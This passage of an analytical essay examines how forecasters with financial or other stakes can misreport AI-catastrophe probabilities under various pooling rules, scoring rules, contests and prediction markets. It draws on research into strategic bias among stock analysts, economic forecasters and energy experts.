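The proof that moving phantoms reward honesty assumes that forecasters care only about the sum of the gaps, in percentage points, between the published figures and their targets (the $\ell_1$ distance). If X reports honestly under independent markets, the gaps are 0 for misuse, 8 for loss of control and 8 for no catastrophe, which add up to 16. If X copies Z's forecast, the rule publishes 1%, 9% and 90%, and the gaps are 8, 8 and 0, which also add up to 16. Under the proof's assumption, X is indifferent. But copying Z cuts the published total risk from 18% to the 10% that X believes, so a shareholder in X's position who cares about that total gains by lying. Dietrich and List count this as manipulation, so the moving-phantom rules don't contradict their theorem.

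The assumption is doubtful for small probabilities. Under it, a rise from 1% to 3% is no worse than a rise from 50% to 52%, although the first triples the risk. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, make a similar complaint about budgets, since somebody who wants 10% for a project may object strongly to its getting nothing. They suggest that people look at ratios instead, and judge a result by the category that gets the smallest fraction of what they wanted for it. People who judge results this way can gain by misreporting under the independent markets rule. Suppose one person wants 80%, 20% and 0% for three categories, and another wants 80%, 0% and 20%. The rule gives 60%, 20% and 20%, so the first person's smallest fraction is 75%. If the first person reports 82%, 18% and 0%, the result becomes 62%, 18% and 20%, and their smallest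 fraction rises to 77.5%.

For ratio preferences, Brandt and colleagues recommend the Nash product rule, which chooses the result that maximizes the product of everyone's smallest fractions. Even groups can't gain by misreporting under this rule. But these preferences fit only some of the people on a risk panel. Z, who believes 1% for each cause, would get a smallest fraction of 84% from the independent markets' forecast, which puts total risk at 18%, and only 20% from a forecast that cut misuse to 0.2% and left the rest almost unchanged. Preferring the first forecast might make sense for a campaigner who fears that a cause will be ignored, but it can't describe a shareholder who fears an alarming headline.

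On the panel of X, Y and Z, the Nash product rule also puts the total risk above what anybody believes:

| Rule | Misuse | Loss of control | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians scaled to 100% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Average | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Smallest total distance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Nash product | 8.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Independent markets | 9% | 9% | 18% |

Even though the reports are honest in every row, an organizer who chose a rule only because it resists lying could multiply the published risk by eight.

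### Later results on moving phantoms

Freeman and colleagues asked whether any other reasonable rules are truthful under the $\ell_1$ assumption, and de Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found some in *Truthful Budget Aggregation*. These rules cap the largest share at a threshold of at least 50% and divide the excess equally among the other categories. They would be useless for risk forecasts. If a panel unanimously believed the risk was 1%, "no catastrophe" would hit the cap and the rule would publish a higher risk. De Berg and colleagues also considered all truthful rules that treat every forecaster alike, treat every category alike, and vary continuously with the reports. They proved that with three categories, there are panels for which every such rule misses the average by 33 percentage points in some category.

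Brandt and colleagues proved that, with at least three forecasters and three categories, no rule under the $\ell_1$ assumption is strategyproof, proportional and efficient. A rule is efficient if no other result would suit somebody better and nobody worse. The most recent paper on the best compromise, *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), presents UtilProp, a proportional moving-phantom rule. On every panel, UtilProp agrees with the reports overall at least as well as any other such rule. Like the $\ell_1$ assumption, the paper measures agreement in percentage points, so its result doesn't help with forecasters who think in ratios or care only about the total.

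No single rule works for both dates and causes, either. Laraki and Varloot prove that with four or more outcomes, any certainty-preserving rule that is truthful both for people who compare curves and for people who add up gaps must be dictatorial. Adding up gaps is also a poor measure for dates, because a forecaster who is certain of 2040 would count a prediction of 2041 as just as wrong as one of 2090. A question that combines date and cause, such as the chance of losing control of AI by 2040 versus misuse by 2040, fits neither family of rules, and Laraki and Varloot leave outcomes with more than one dimension to future research.

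## Can payment or betting make forecasters with stakes report honestly?

Strategyproof pooling rules only give people a reason to report their targets. To learn what a shareholder believes, an organizer has to pay for accuracy. The standard method is a proper scoring rule, which bases the payment on the forecast and the outcome so that people expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe.

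### What a stake does to a scoring rule

Suppose the organizer charges each forecaster a penalty of $a(r-x)^2$, where $r$ is the report and $x$ is the outcome (1 or 0). This is the Brier score multiplied by $a$. (A flat fee in advance can make people willing to take part.) A forecaster who believes the probability is $p$ expects to lose

$$a\left[p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2\right]=a(r-p)^2+a\,p(1-p)$$

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, so the best report is $r=p$.

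Now suppose the forecaster would gain $b$ dollars if the group figure rose from 0 to 1, and proportionally less for a smaller rise. If the organizer publishes the average of $n$ reports, the forecaster chooses $r$ to maximize $br/n-a(r-p)^2$, and the best report becomes

$$r=p+\frac{b}{2an}$$

With 50 forecasters, a stake of $100,000 and a penalty scale $a$ of $1,000, the formula adds 100 percentage points, so the forecaster reports 100% whatever they believe. Limiting the distortion to one point requires an $a$ of $100,000, as large as the stake. A larger panel lowers the $a$ needed for each person, but the total across all forecasters stays at $5 million.

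Stakes in AI can be much larger. For example, an Anthropic employee might hold $44 million in shares and think the price would fall by 1% if the group figure rose from 0 to 1, which makes $b$ −$440,000. If LEAP averaged its 339 forecasts, it would need a penalty scale of about $65,000 per person, or $22 million in all, to keep such employees' reports within a percentage point of their beliefs.

If a forecaster's stake and the penalty scale are both $100,000, reporting one point too high on a panel of 50 brings in $20 and costs $10 in expectation. Most people might not bother to cheat for a net gain of $10. But one extra point doubles a forecast of 1%, and limiting the distortion to a tenth of a point requires a penalty scale of $1 million.

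The logarithmic scoring rule is cheaper for rare events. It charges $-a\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and the distortion becomes $b\,r(1-r)/(an)$. For a belief of 1%, setting $a$ to about $22,000 keeps the distortion to a tenth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe happened, that forecaster would owe about $98,000, compared with nearly $1 million under the quadratic rule. A forecaster who had reported 0% would owe an infinite amount, so organizers who use this rule usually refuse reports of 0% and 100%.

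Pooling reports by their median changes who can gain from misreporting. Suppose everyone on a large panel has a $100,000 stake in a higher figure, the penalty scale is also $100,000, and the next report above the median is 0.1 points away. One person can raise the median by at most 0.1 points, which is worth $100 to them. Someone whose belief is exactly at the median can do this for a penalty of 10 cents. Someone four points below the median would have to pay more than $160 to get past it, so they report honestly. People above the median can't raise it, so even a small penalty gives them a reason to report their exact belief, which the median alone does not.

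This protection is weaker when the forecasts are very close together or very far apart. On a question about a rare event, half the panel may be within three points below the median, and if they all report numbers above it, the median rises by much more than 0.1 points. On the invented panel of five, C can gain $5,000 by raising the median from 5% to 10%, for a penalty of $250.

### A stake in the event itself

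Forecasters can also stand to gain or lose money from the event itself, whatever the panel publishes. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of subjective probability theory, argued that small enough payments make a forecaster's attitude to risk irrelevant. In *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, Kadane and Winkler (1987) found that small payments are not enough, because the forecaster's fortune must also be independent of the event. Their 1988 paper, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, covers lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. Outside stakes can distort forecasts elicited by any of these methods.

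Most people value an extra dollar more when they are poorer, so paying them under a scoring rule can distort their reports. If a forecaster has logarithmic utility and the payments are tiny, they do best by reporting the odds they believe, multiplied by the ratio of their wealth without the event to their wealth with it. A shareholder who puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2040 at 50%, and expects to be four times richer if it arrives, does best by reporting 20%, because the payment is worth more to them if the technology fails to arrive. A shareholder who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and would lose nine tenths of their wealth in it, does best by reporting about 9%. In the second case the scoring rule works as insurance and pushes the report up, whereas a wish to protect the share price would push it down.

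Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, tested this on 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Participants estimated the chances of dice rolls with true probabilities from 3% to 90%, and a quadratic scoring rule paid them up to 4,000 CFA francs (about $9). Some also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. The bonus lowered their reports for most events with a chance above 25%, and the larger bonus lowered them further, though by less than the theory predicted. It made no obvious difference for the least likely events, which most resemble an AI catastrophe.

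Paying more didn't help. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, reports moved closer to 50%, which is too high for a rare event. Risk-averse people report this way because it evens out their payment between the two outcomes. Participants who received a flat fee and only imagined the payments gave less biased but noisier answers. Armantier and Treich also cite a 1995 proof by Karni and Safra that methods based on people's trade-offs between payoffs can't recover unbiased beliefs when the experimenter can't observe the stakes.

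### Paying experts for what the decision costs them

If the organizer knows the stake, the payment can cancel it. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* studies a decision maker who consults one expert and acts on the forecast. Suppose a government will regulate if the expert puts the risk above 3%, and the expert believes it is 4% but would lose $100,000 from regulation. Lowering the report by one point avoids the whole loss, so the quadratic penalty would need a scale of $1 billion to prevent the lie. A sharp threshold makes lying far more attractive than the smooth stake in the earlier formula does.

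Boutilier starts with an ordinary proper scoring rule and subtracts whatever the expert gains from the decision. In the example, the government pays the expert $100,000 extra if it regulates. The expert then no longer cares what the government decides, so the scoring rule makes honesty their best strategy. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal for such an expert has this form. The expert doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, as long as they can check afterwards what the government decided.

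The government has to know the stake exactly to guarantee honesty. If it knows the stake only to within $10,000, the expert can gain up to $10,000 by lying. With a quadratic penalty scale of $100,000, that gain would make it worthwhile to misstate the forecast by up to 32 percentage points. Boutilier suggests making the penalties steep only near the thresholds, since a lie that doesn't change the decision does no harm.

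This would be hard to apply to an AI risk panel. No single decision maker acts on the pooled forecast, and the organizer would in effect be insuring AI shareholders against regulation. With several experts, a later forecast can overturn the decision that an earlier one would have caused, so an expert may misreport just to collect the compensation. Boutilier calls this problem challenging to overcome. He also advises consulting experts whose stakes are small or who want the same things as the decision maker. For AI, following that advice would exclude many of the people who know most about the newest systems.

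### Why catastrophes defeat payment

All of these payments depend on forecasters being able to collect after the event. If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody can collect, so the only penalty that matters is $ar^2$, which applies if the catastrophe doesn't happen. That penalty is smallest for a report of zero, so a forecaster who cares only about the payment reports zero whatever they believe.

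Some people could survive the catastrophe that LEAP asks about, but money might buy much less afterwards. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much to a survivor, forecasters do best by reporting a tenth of the odds they believe, so someone who believes 5% would report about 0.5%.

Payment would also come late. At 5% interest, $100,000 in 2050 is worth about $31,000 in 2026, so the organizer has to promise more than three times the present value it wants to offer. A share price, however, can move the day the panel publishes its figure.

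Two people can bet on extinction if the doubter pays in advance and the worrier repays with interest if the world survives. For $100 paid in 2026 at 5% interest, a borrower who saw no risk of extinction would agree to repay up to $323 in 2050, and one who put the risk at 10% would agree to repay up to $358. An interest rate less than half a percentage point higher would raise the repayment by the same amount, so the repayment they agree on reflects the worrier's credit as much as the risk of extinction.

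Even if everyone could collect, the outcome of a rare event gives little information about who was right. Suppose the true chance is 2%, and one forecaster says 2% while another says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, which is 98% likely, the second forecaster gets the better score. With a quadratic scoring rule, the first forecaster's expected lead would be twice as large as its standard deviation only after about 3,100 independent questions of this kind, which is more than anyone could ask about the end of civilization.

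### Scoring forecasters against one another

An organizer can avoid waiting for the outcome by scoring forecasts against other people's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring divides the forecasters into two groups and pays each person for how accurately they predict the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to be honest and well informed, each person's best prediction is close to their best estimate of the risk.

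However, a forecaster with unusual beliefs has a reason to hide them. If E believes 30% but expects the other group's median to be 5%, E does best by reporting 5%. Everyone also gets full payment if both groups report 0.1%, whether or not anybody believes it. When forecasters have stakes, the penalty still has to be as large as before, and the distortion now compounds. If everyone wants a higher figure, each person reports a point or so more than they expect from the other group, whose members are doing the same, so the only stable result is 100%. When forecasters are scored against the actual outcome, each adds that point only once.

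Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards people for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. This is meant to encourage honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so their true opinion is the one most likely to be more common than predicted. The score for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and there is a separate reward for predicting well.

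A group can profit from this by lying in a way that others don't predict. Suppose 20 people on a panel of 100 believe the risk is above 5%, and everybody predicts that 20% will say so. If all are honest, the bonus for both answers is zero. If ten others falsely say "above 5%", the share giving that answer rises to 30% and each of them earns $\ln(30/20)=0.41$, while the honest people who say "below" each lose 0.13. The liars are paid more and also make the panel's result more alarming.

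A self-resolving market closes at a random moment and pays earlier traders according to the last forecast instead of the outcome. A last trader with a stake in the result therefore sets both the published forecast and everyone else's payment. If other traders expect this, they profit by moving the price towards that trader's target first.

### Quick questions and questions about the panel

Organizers can also ask about something that will happen soon, such as how a model will score on a test next year, and use the results to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. But someone with a stake can answer the short-term questions truthfully to build a good record, then use the extra influence to misreport what they expect for 2050, which nobody can check yet.

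AI company staff may also be able to affect the answers to questions that resolve soon. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models this with two players who first trade in a market on the result of a vote and then take part in the vote. A lab employee who forecasts a release date and can delay the release is in a similar position, and payment for accuracy gives them a reason to make the forecast come true.

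In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress to its LEAP panel and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match. This gives the organizers something definite to score, even if people in 2030 still disagree about how fast progress was. But the institute first reported the average answer of 23% for "rapid" as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the institute corrected its report. According to the new wording, quoted in a comment under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

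The two statements can differ widely. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 10%. They expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 15% otherwise, because some people are more easily impressed. The expected share is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than twice the expert's own probability. Because the wording is easy to misread, some respondents may have given their own probability instead, and we can't tell who did from the answers alone.

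Panelists can also game such questions, because the people who make the forecast will later decide the result. One vote among 339 moves the share by only 0.3 points, but a bloc of company staff who would rather not alarm regulators could forecast a low share for "rapid" in 2025, vote against it in 2030, and get a good score.

### Contests reward extreme reports

Paying every forecaster is expensive, so organizers often give a prize to only the most accurate one. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can reward exaggeration. Suppose two forecasters believe that an event is 80% and 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think is 20% likely. If the first instead reports more than 90% while the other stays honest, they win whenever the event happens, which they think is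 80% likely.

When a contest covers rare events, reporting zero can raise a forecaster's chance of winning. Suppose it covers ten independent catastrophes, each with a 5% chance, and everyone else honestly reports 5% for each. Someone who reports zero for all ten wins if none of them happens, which is about 60% likely. If forecasters do this to win the prize, the published average falls, even if none of them cares about the average.

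People do play contests this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He modeled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best unless it involves chance. Without chance, there are only finitely many ways for the contest to turn out but infinitely many possible reports, so some lies must do just as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery for the prize. If $S_i$ is forecaster $i$'s score on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average score of the others, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

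$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(S_i-\bar S_{-i}\right)$$

These probabilities add up to 1, and forecasters can raise their own chance of winning only by raising their expected score, so honest reporting is best for people who care only about the prize. For someone with an outside stake, a prize of $V$ works like a penalty scale of $V/n$, so the distortion is $b/(2V)$. Limiting the distortion from a $100,000 stake to one percentage point again takes $5 million.

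The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the most accurate forecaster. A version with a separate lottery for each event almost always picks the best forecaster if there are enough events, but it assumes that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. This assumption rarely holds for AI forecasts, since news of a breakthrough would change most of them at once.

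Covering many questions does not guarantee that an ordinary forecasting contest will produce honest reports, contrary to a common view. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one forecaster knows that each event is 90% likely to go a certain way, while the rivals know nothing and report about 50%. With 32 or more events, the expert does better by reporting 70% than by staying close to 90%, because a moderate report protects their lead. So the best forecaster in a contest may understate what they know, while weaker ones exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each thinks they could win and neither is sure what the other will report.

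Exaggeration can sometimes make the group figure more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which the simple average of strategic contest entries is more accurate than the average of honest ones. When people have separate evidence, averaging their honest forecasts loses some of that information, and exaggeration can make up for the loss. This result depends on the forecasters wanting to win the contest. A campaigner or shareholder instead exaggerates in the direction of their stake, which may be the opposite of where the evidence points.

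### Forecasters who collude can profit for certain

Even with no outside stake, people who know each other can collude to earn more from a proper scoring rule than they would by reporting honestly. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues give an example in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*. Three people forecast rain at 20%, 40% and 60%, and a quadratic rule pays each up to $1. Honest reports earn them $1.84 in total if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If all three report their average, 40%, they earn $1.92 or $2.52. They gain 8 cents whether or not it rains, and can split the gain so that everyone is better off.

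If forecasters all report their average belief, their combined gain always equals the sum of the squared distances between their beliefs and that average, multiplied by the penalty scale. On the invented panel, with a scale of $100,000, all five can report 9.6% and together gain $5,692 for certain. The published average doesn't change, but the median rises from 5% to 9.6%, and the record no longer shows that they disagree. If they also want a higher published figure, they could all report about 20% and, judged by their average belief, still expect to lose nothing compared with reporting honestly.

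A middleman can make the same profit without the forecasters knowing. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows that the middleman is guaranteed a profit if they pay experts by a scoring rule, pool the forecasts in the way that matches that rule, and sell the pooled forecast under the same rule. The matching pool is the average for the quadratic rule and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic rule.

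According to Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that every strictly proper rule that pays people only for their own forecasts lets them collude for a certain profit, as do several rules that compare forecasters. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues designed a rule that prevents this as long as all reports stay at least a fixed distance from 0% and 100%. But with five forecasters and reports between 10% and 90%, the payments could reach trillions of dollars. Scaling them down leaves some panels with almost no reward for accuracy, and the problem is worse for reports near 1%. A more practical rule pays everyone the score of the median report plus a simple bonus, such as a dollar for being on the right side of 50%. Colluders then can't make a certain profit, and honesty is never worse than lying, though not always better.

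### Betting markets

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and the share price serves as the group's forecast. If someone pushes the price away from the truth, other traders can profit by trading against them, so manipulation should be expensive and short-lived.

*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) analyzes a market with two traders. The first gains from a high final price, like a vaccine company trading on the severity of a flu season. If everyone knows about the company's stake, the market can still reveal all the traders' information. A company with evidence of a bad season can push the price so high that a company without such evidence would lose too much by copying it. The second trader can then infer what the company knows and correct the price. This works only for some combinations of beliefs and stakes, and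 even then there are other equilibria in which the company's trade conceals some or all of its information. If the second trader is unsure whether the company has a stake, and the stake would be large, the market can't reveal all the information.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006). Half the traders received extra money for higher prices, and everyone knew such traders existed but not who they were. The manipulators tried to raise prices, but the other traders were willing to trade at lower ones, and prices were as accurate as they would have been without manipulation. Traders who suspected a bias in a known direction could correct for it. On an AI question, the direction of the bias would be harder to guess, because shareholders and campaigners may push prices in opposite directions.

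Outside the laboratory, manipulation can last much longer. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a website with about 10,000 active users at the time. They placed bets that raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, lowered it by five points in others, and left the rest alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly within the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders, more activity or a matching market on another website were harder to manipulate. A smaller experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave similar results. By contrast, bets that an economist placed at a racetrack in the 1990s had lost their effect within about 20 minutes, although he also canceled them before the race.

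Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their bets' effect on prices may have lasted because a five-point change still left a plausible price, and that a much larger change might not have persuaded anybody. A five-point change could raise a forecast of AI catastrophe from 5% to 10%, and serious people have given both numbers.

Suppose an organizer runs a market on whether a catastrophe will happen by 2050, using the logarithmic market scoring rule, a common formula for automated markets. The starting price is 50%, and the organizer is willing to lose at most $10,000. Once the price has settled at 5%, a campaigner who agrees with it can still raise it to 10% by buying shares for about $780. At the campaigner's own belief those shares are worth $539, so doubling the published risk has an expected cost of $241. A trader who wants to bring the price back to 5% has to spend $10,000 on shares that pay about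 $10,780 if there is no catastrophe. If the risk is 5%, the trader's expected profit is also $241. That is a return of 2.4% over 24 years, less than a savings account would pay in a single year.

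## Do experts with stakes exaggerate in other fields?

Forecasters may not misreport even when doing so is easy and profitable. Researchers have looked for strategic forecasts mainly in finance and economics, where many forecasters have publicly identified employers and outcomes are known soon. A slanted forecast may come from lying, sincere bias or selection, and the studies differ mostly in how well they separate the three.

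### One analyst, two audiences

Stock analysts at banks and brokerages publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares and, separately, forecasts of its earnings. Their employers profit from optimism, because they earn commissions when customers buy shares and fees when companies hire them to sell new ones. Analysts' recommendations are too positive on average, but that alone doesn't show that analysts are insincere. An analyst who has followed a company for years may come to admire it, and banks may hire people who are already optimistic.

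Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared each analyst's recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. One who exaggerates on purpose has reason to do so only in the recommendation, because small investors tend to take recommendations at face value, while professional investors discount them and study the earnings forecasts. Company managers also like a low earnings forecast because beating it makes them look good.

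Analysts whose employers had helped a company sell its shares recommended those shares more warmly than other analysts did, but their earnings forecasts were less optimistic. Malmendier and Shanthikumar concluded that strategic distortion was common and grew with analysts' conflicts of interest. Sincere bias or hiring optimists would have raised the earnings forecasts too. A share can be a good buy even if next quarter's earnings will be modest, so a warm recommendation and a low forecast can both be sincere. But that wouldn't explain why the mismatch is larger for analysts with conflicts.

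During the dot-com bubble, Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch praised technology stocks in public and called the same stocks "dogs" in private emails that later became public. He settled with the US securities regulator without admitting or denying its allegations of fraud. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, describe this case and look for the same behavior in China. Of the 123,097 recommendations they collected there from 2010 to 2016, 95% were "buy" or "strong buy" and about 0.1% were "sell" or "strong sell".

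They could not listen to private conversations, so they used a contest in which fund managers vote confidentially for the best analysts. For each pair of manager and analyst, they measured the share of the stocks the manager sold that the analyst was publicly recommending. Managers were more likely to vote for analysts whose public advice they had traded against, whereas simple disagreement should have made them less likely to. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this share was associated with an increase in the chance of a first-choice vote equal to 10% of the average chance. Managers were also more likely to vote for an analyst after the stocks they had sold did badly, which makes sense if the analyst had privately warned them.

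The recommended stocks that these managers sold rose by 1.24% more than expected around the day of the recommendation, then lost most of that gain over the next 40 trading days, which cost the public money. Hirshleifer and colleagues argue that analysts keep their public advice imprecise to protect the value of what they tell clients. So a stake can make a public forecast less informative without pushing it up or down.

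### Competing for attention

Economic forecasters have less reason to talk the economy up or down, but many of them want to be noticed. Business newspapers and newsletters print dozens of named forecasts side by side and later celebrate whoever came closest, while rarely mentioning who did worst. In a model by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a forecaster who announces growth of $x$ expects a wage of

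$$w - s(x-\mu)^2 + bP\,\frac{f(x)}{n(x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the growth rate that everyone expects on average, $f(x)$ is the probability that $x$ turns out to be right, and $n(x)$ is the number of forecasters who announce it. $P$ is the value of the publicity for being right, which the winners share. The employer's rewards for accuracy and publicity are $s$ and $b$, and $w$ is the rest of the expected wage.

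Forecasters who are rewarded only for accuracy all announce $\mu$. Suppose instead that they are rewarded only with publicity, which is split among those whose forecast proves right. Suppose also that 100 forecasters all agree on a 20% chance of 1% growth, a 60% chance of 2% and a 20% chance of 3%. If they all announced 2%, one who switched to 3% would have a 20% chance of getting all the publicity, instead of a 60% chance of getting a hundredth of it. Forecasters therefore keep switching until 20 announce 1%, 60 announce 2% and 20 announce 3%, so they appear to disagree widely even though they all hold the same beliefs.

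The average is still 2%, and Laster and colleagues prove that it is unbiased whenever the probabilities are symmetric around $\mu$. The median is also 2% here, but it would fail on a rare yes/no event. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe a catastrophe has a 5% chance and want only the publicity for calling it correctly. Five would predict it outright and 95 would rule it out. The average would be 5%, matching their shared belief, but the median would be zero. The median's protection against manipulation doesn't apply because these forecasters aren't trying to move the pooled forecast toward a target.

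To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial companies to stay close to the average forecast because they use forecasts for planning. They expected independent consultants to stray further because their business depends on being well known. In a typical year, industrial companies' forecasts were 0.37 percentage points from the average, and independent consultants' were 0.82 points away. The type of employer explained 10% of the variation in these distances.

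The type of firm explained less than 1% of the variation in direction, so there was no sign that some types consistently forecast higher growth because they wanted it. This is a weak null result, as Laster and colleagues admit, because their categories don't divide firms into those that gain from growth and those that don't. They contrast it with a 1990 study by Takatoshi Ito, who found that forecasts of the dollar-yen exchange rate leaned towards whatever would benefit the forecaster's employer. Ito could not tell whether the forecasters were deceiving their readers or themselves.

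The gap between consultants and industrial companies also has innocent explanations. Independent forecasters had the largest errors, so some may have had worse models. People with unusual views may also prefer to work for themselves. Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect. But the desire for publicity does help explain why firms kept publishing forecasts that differed from the average, even though the average was more accurate than 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records to compare.

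### Protecting a reputation

A forecaster who wants to look well informed may have the opposite incentive. *Reputational Cheap Talk* (Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2006) models an expert who sends a message to an evaluator and cares only about how able the evaluator will think they are once the outcome is known.

For example, suppose public information points to 2% growth and an expert's own evidence, which is equally reliable, points to 4%. The honest forecast is 3%. An evaluator who expects honesty will infer from a 3% forecast that the expert's evidence pointed to 4%. But the expert expects growth of about 3%, so evidence pointing to 3% would look more impressive once the result is known. The expert therefore announces 2.5%, halfway between the honest forecast and the public estimate, so that the evaluator infers that the evidence pointed to 3%.

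Once evaluators expect this shading, they correct for it, which gives the expert a reason to shade further. Evaluators can then no longer believe exact forecasts. In equilibrium, forecasts are unbiased but vague, conveying little more than "higher than expected" or "lower than expected".

Experts have an especially strong incentive to hide bad news about rare events. Suppose everybody thinks a catastrophe is 5% likely, and an expert gets a warning from a method that is right 80% of the time. The expert should then put the risk at about 17%. But there is still about an 83% chance that the catastrophe won't happen and anybody who predicted it will look foolish, so an expert who has to say yes or no and cares only about looking competent will say no.

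Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested in a laboratory whether people report honestly when others are judging how well informed they are. Volunteers reported on an uncertain state of the world, and the judges compared their reports with the truth. As the theory predicts, people reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain. But many were honest even when it hurt them, and the judges put too much weight on whether a report was right.

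*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests for accuracy and bias in a single model. Reputation pulls forecasts together and contests push them apart, so a forecaster who feels both pressures equally could look honest. Clustered forecasts can therefore come from concern for reputation as well as from real agreement, and scattered forecasts can come from trying to win a contest as well as from real disagreement.

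### Strategy or overconfidence?

Newer studies look at how forecasters revise their numbers. A forecaster who wants to stand out can be expected to overweight their own evidence and underweight news that everybody has. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found both patterns in surveys of professional forecasters. The bias disappeared in forecasts made without strategic incentives, as one would expect if the incentives caused it. The version published in 2026 adds more tests and a way to correct the data.

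Sincere overconfidence would also lead people to overweight their own evidence. Adam, Kuang and Xie, in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, split revisions in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters into responses to public news and responses to everything else. Forecasters overreacted to information other than public news at almost every horizon and for almost every variable, and the paper shows that overconfidence can account for this. They also stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs. The survey publishes individual forecasts under code numbers instead of names, so participants can't win publicity through it, but they might still submit the forecasts they have already given to clients.

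Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, also lean towards overconfidence as the explanation. They found that individuals revise their forecasts too much while the average moves too little, and that this holds in the euro area and among people who don't call themselves professional forecasters. This last group has no employer to please or clients to attract, so strategy is unlikely to explain their behavior.

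Some of the apparent biases may not be stable. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested whether the patterns researchers had found in past forecast errors could have predicted later errors, using only the information available at the time. Often they couldn't, though a consistent bias in interest rate forecasts was among the few that could.

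Strategic forecasts can also be informative. Félix, Kräussl and Stork (2021), in *Strategic bias and popularity effect in the prediction of economic surprises*, argue that forecasters usually stay near the median and make a bold forecast only when they think they know something others don't. For many US indicators, when a few bold forecasts skewed the distribution, the skew helped to predict the market's surprise at the official figure. An organizer who publishes only the median would discard that information.

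A randomized experiment described on the Social Science Prediction Platform may settle some of this. Its participants are financial experts in a monthly survey by ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim. The researchers tell a random subset of them what share of their colleagues gave a lower forecast than they did in the previous survey, then track whether they move towards their colleagues' forecasts or away from them.

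### Energy costs and drug approvals

Surveys of energy experts look more like AI risk panels than growth forecasts do, because their questions concern the distant future and their respondents include people whose livelihood depends on the technology. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three surveys from the United States and Europe about the cost of nuclear power in 2030. Industry experts expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did.

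Anyone who assumed that the industry would understate its costs would have adjusted the figures in the wrong direction. Industry experts may know more about real construction costs, or they may want governments to think nuclear power needs more support. The survey data cannot separate these explanations because each expert spoke to only one audience.

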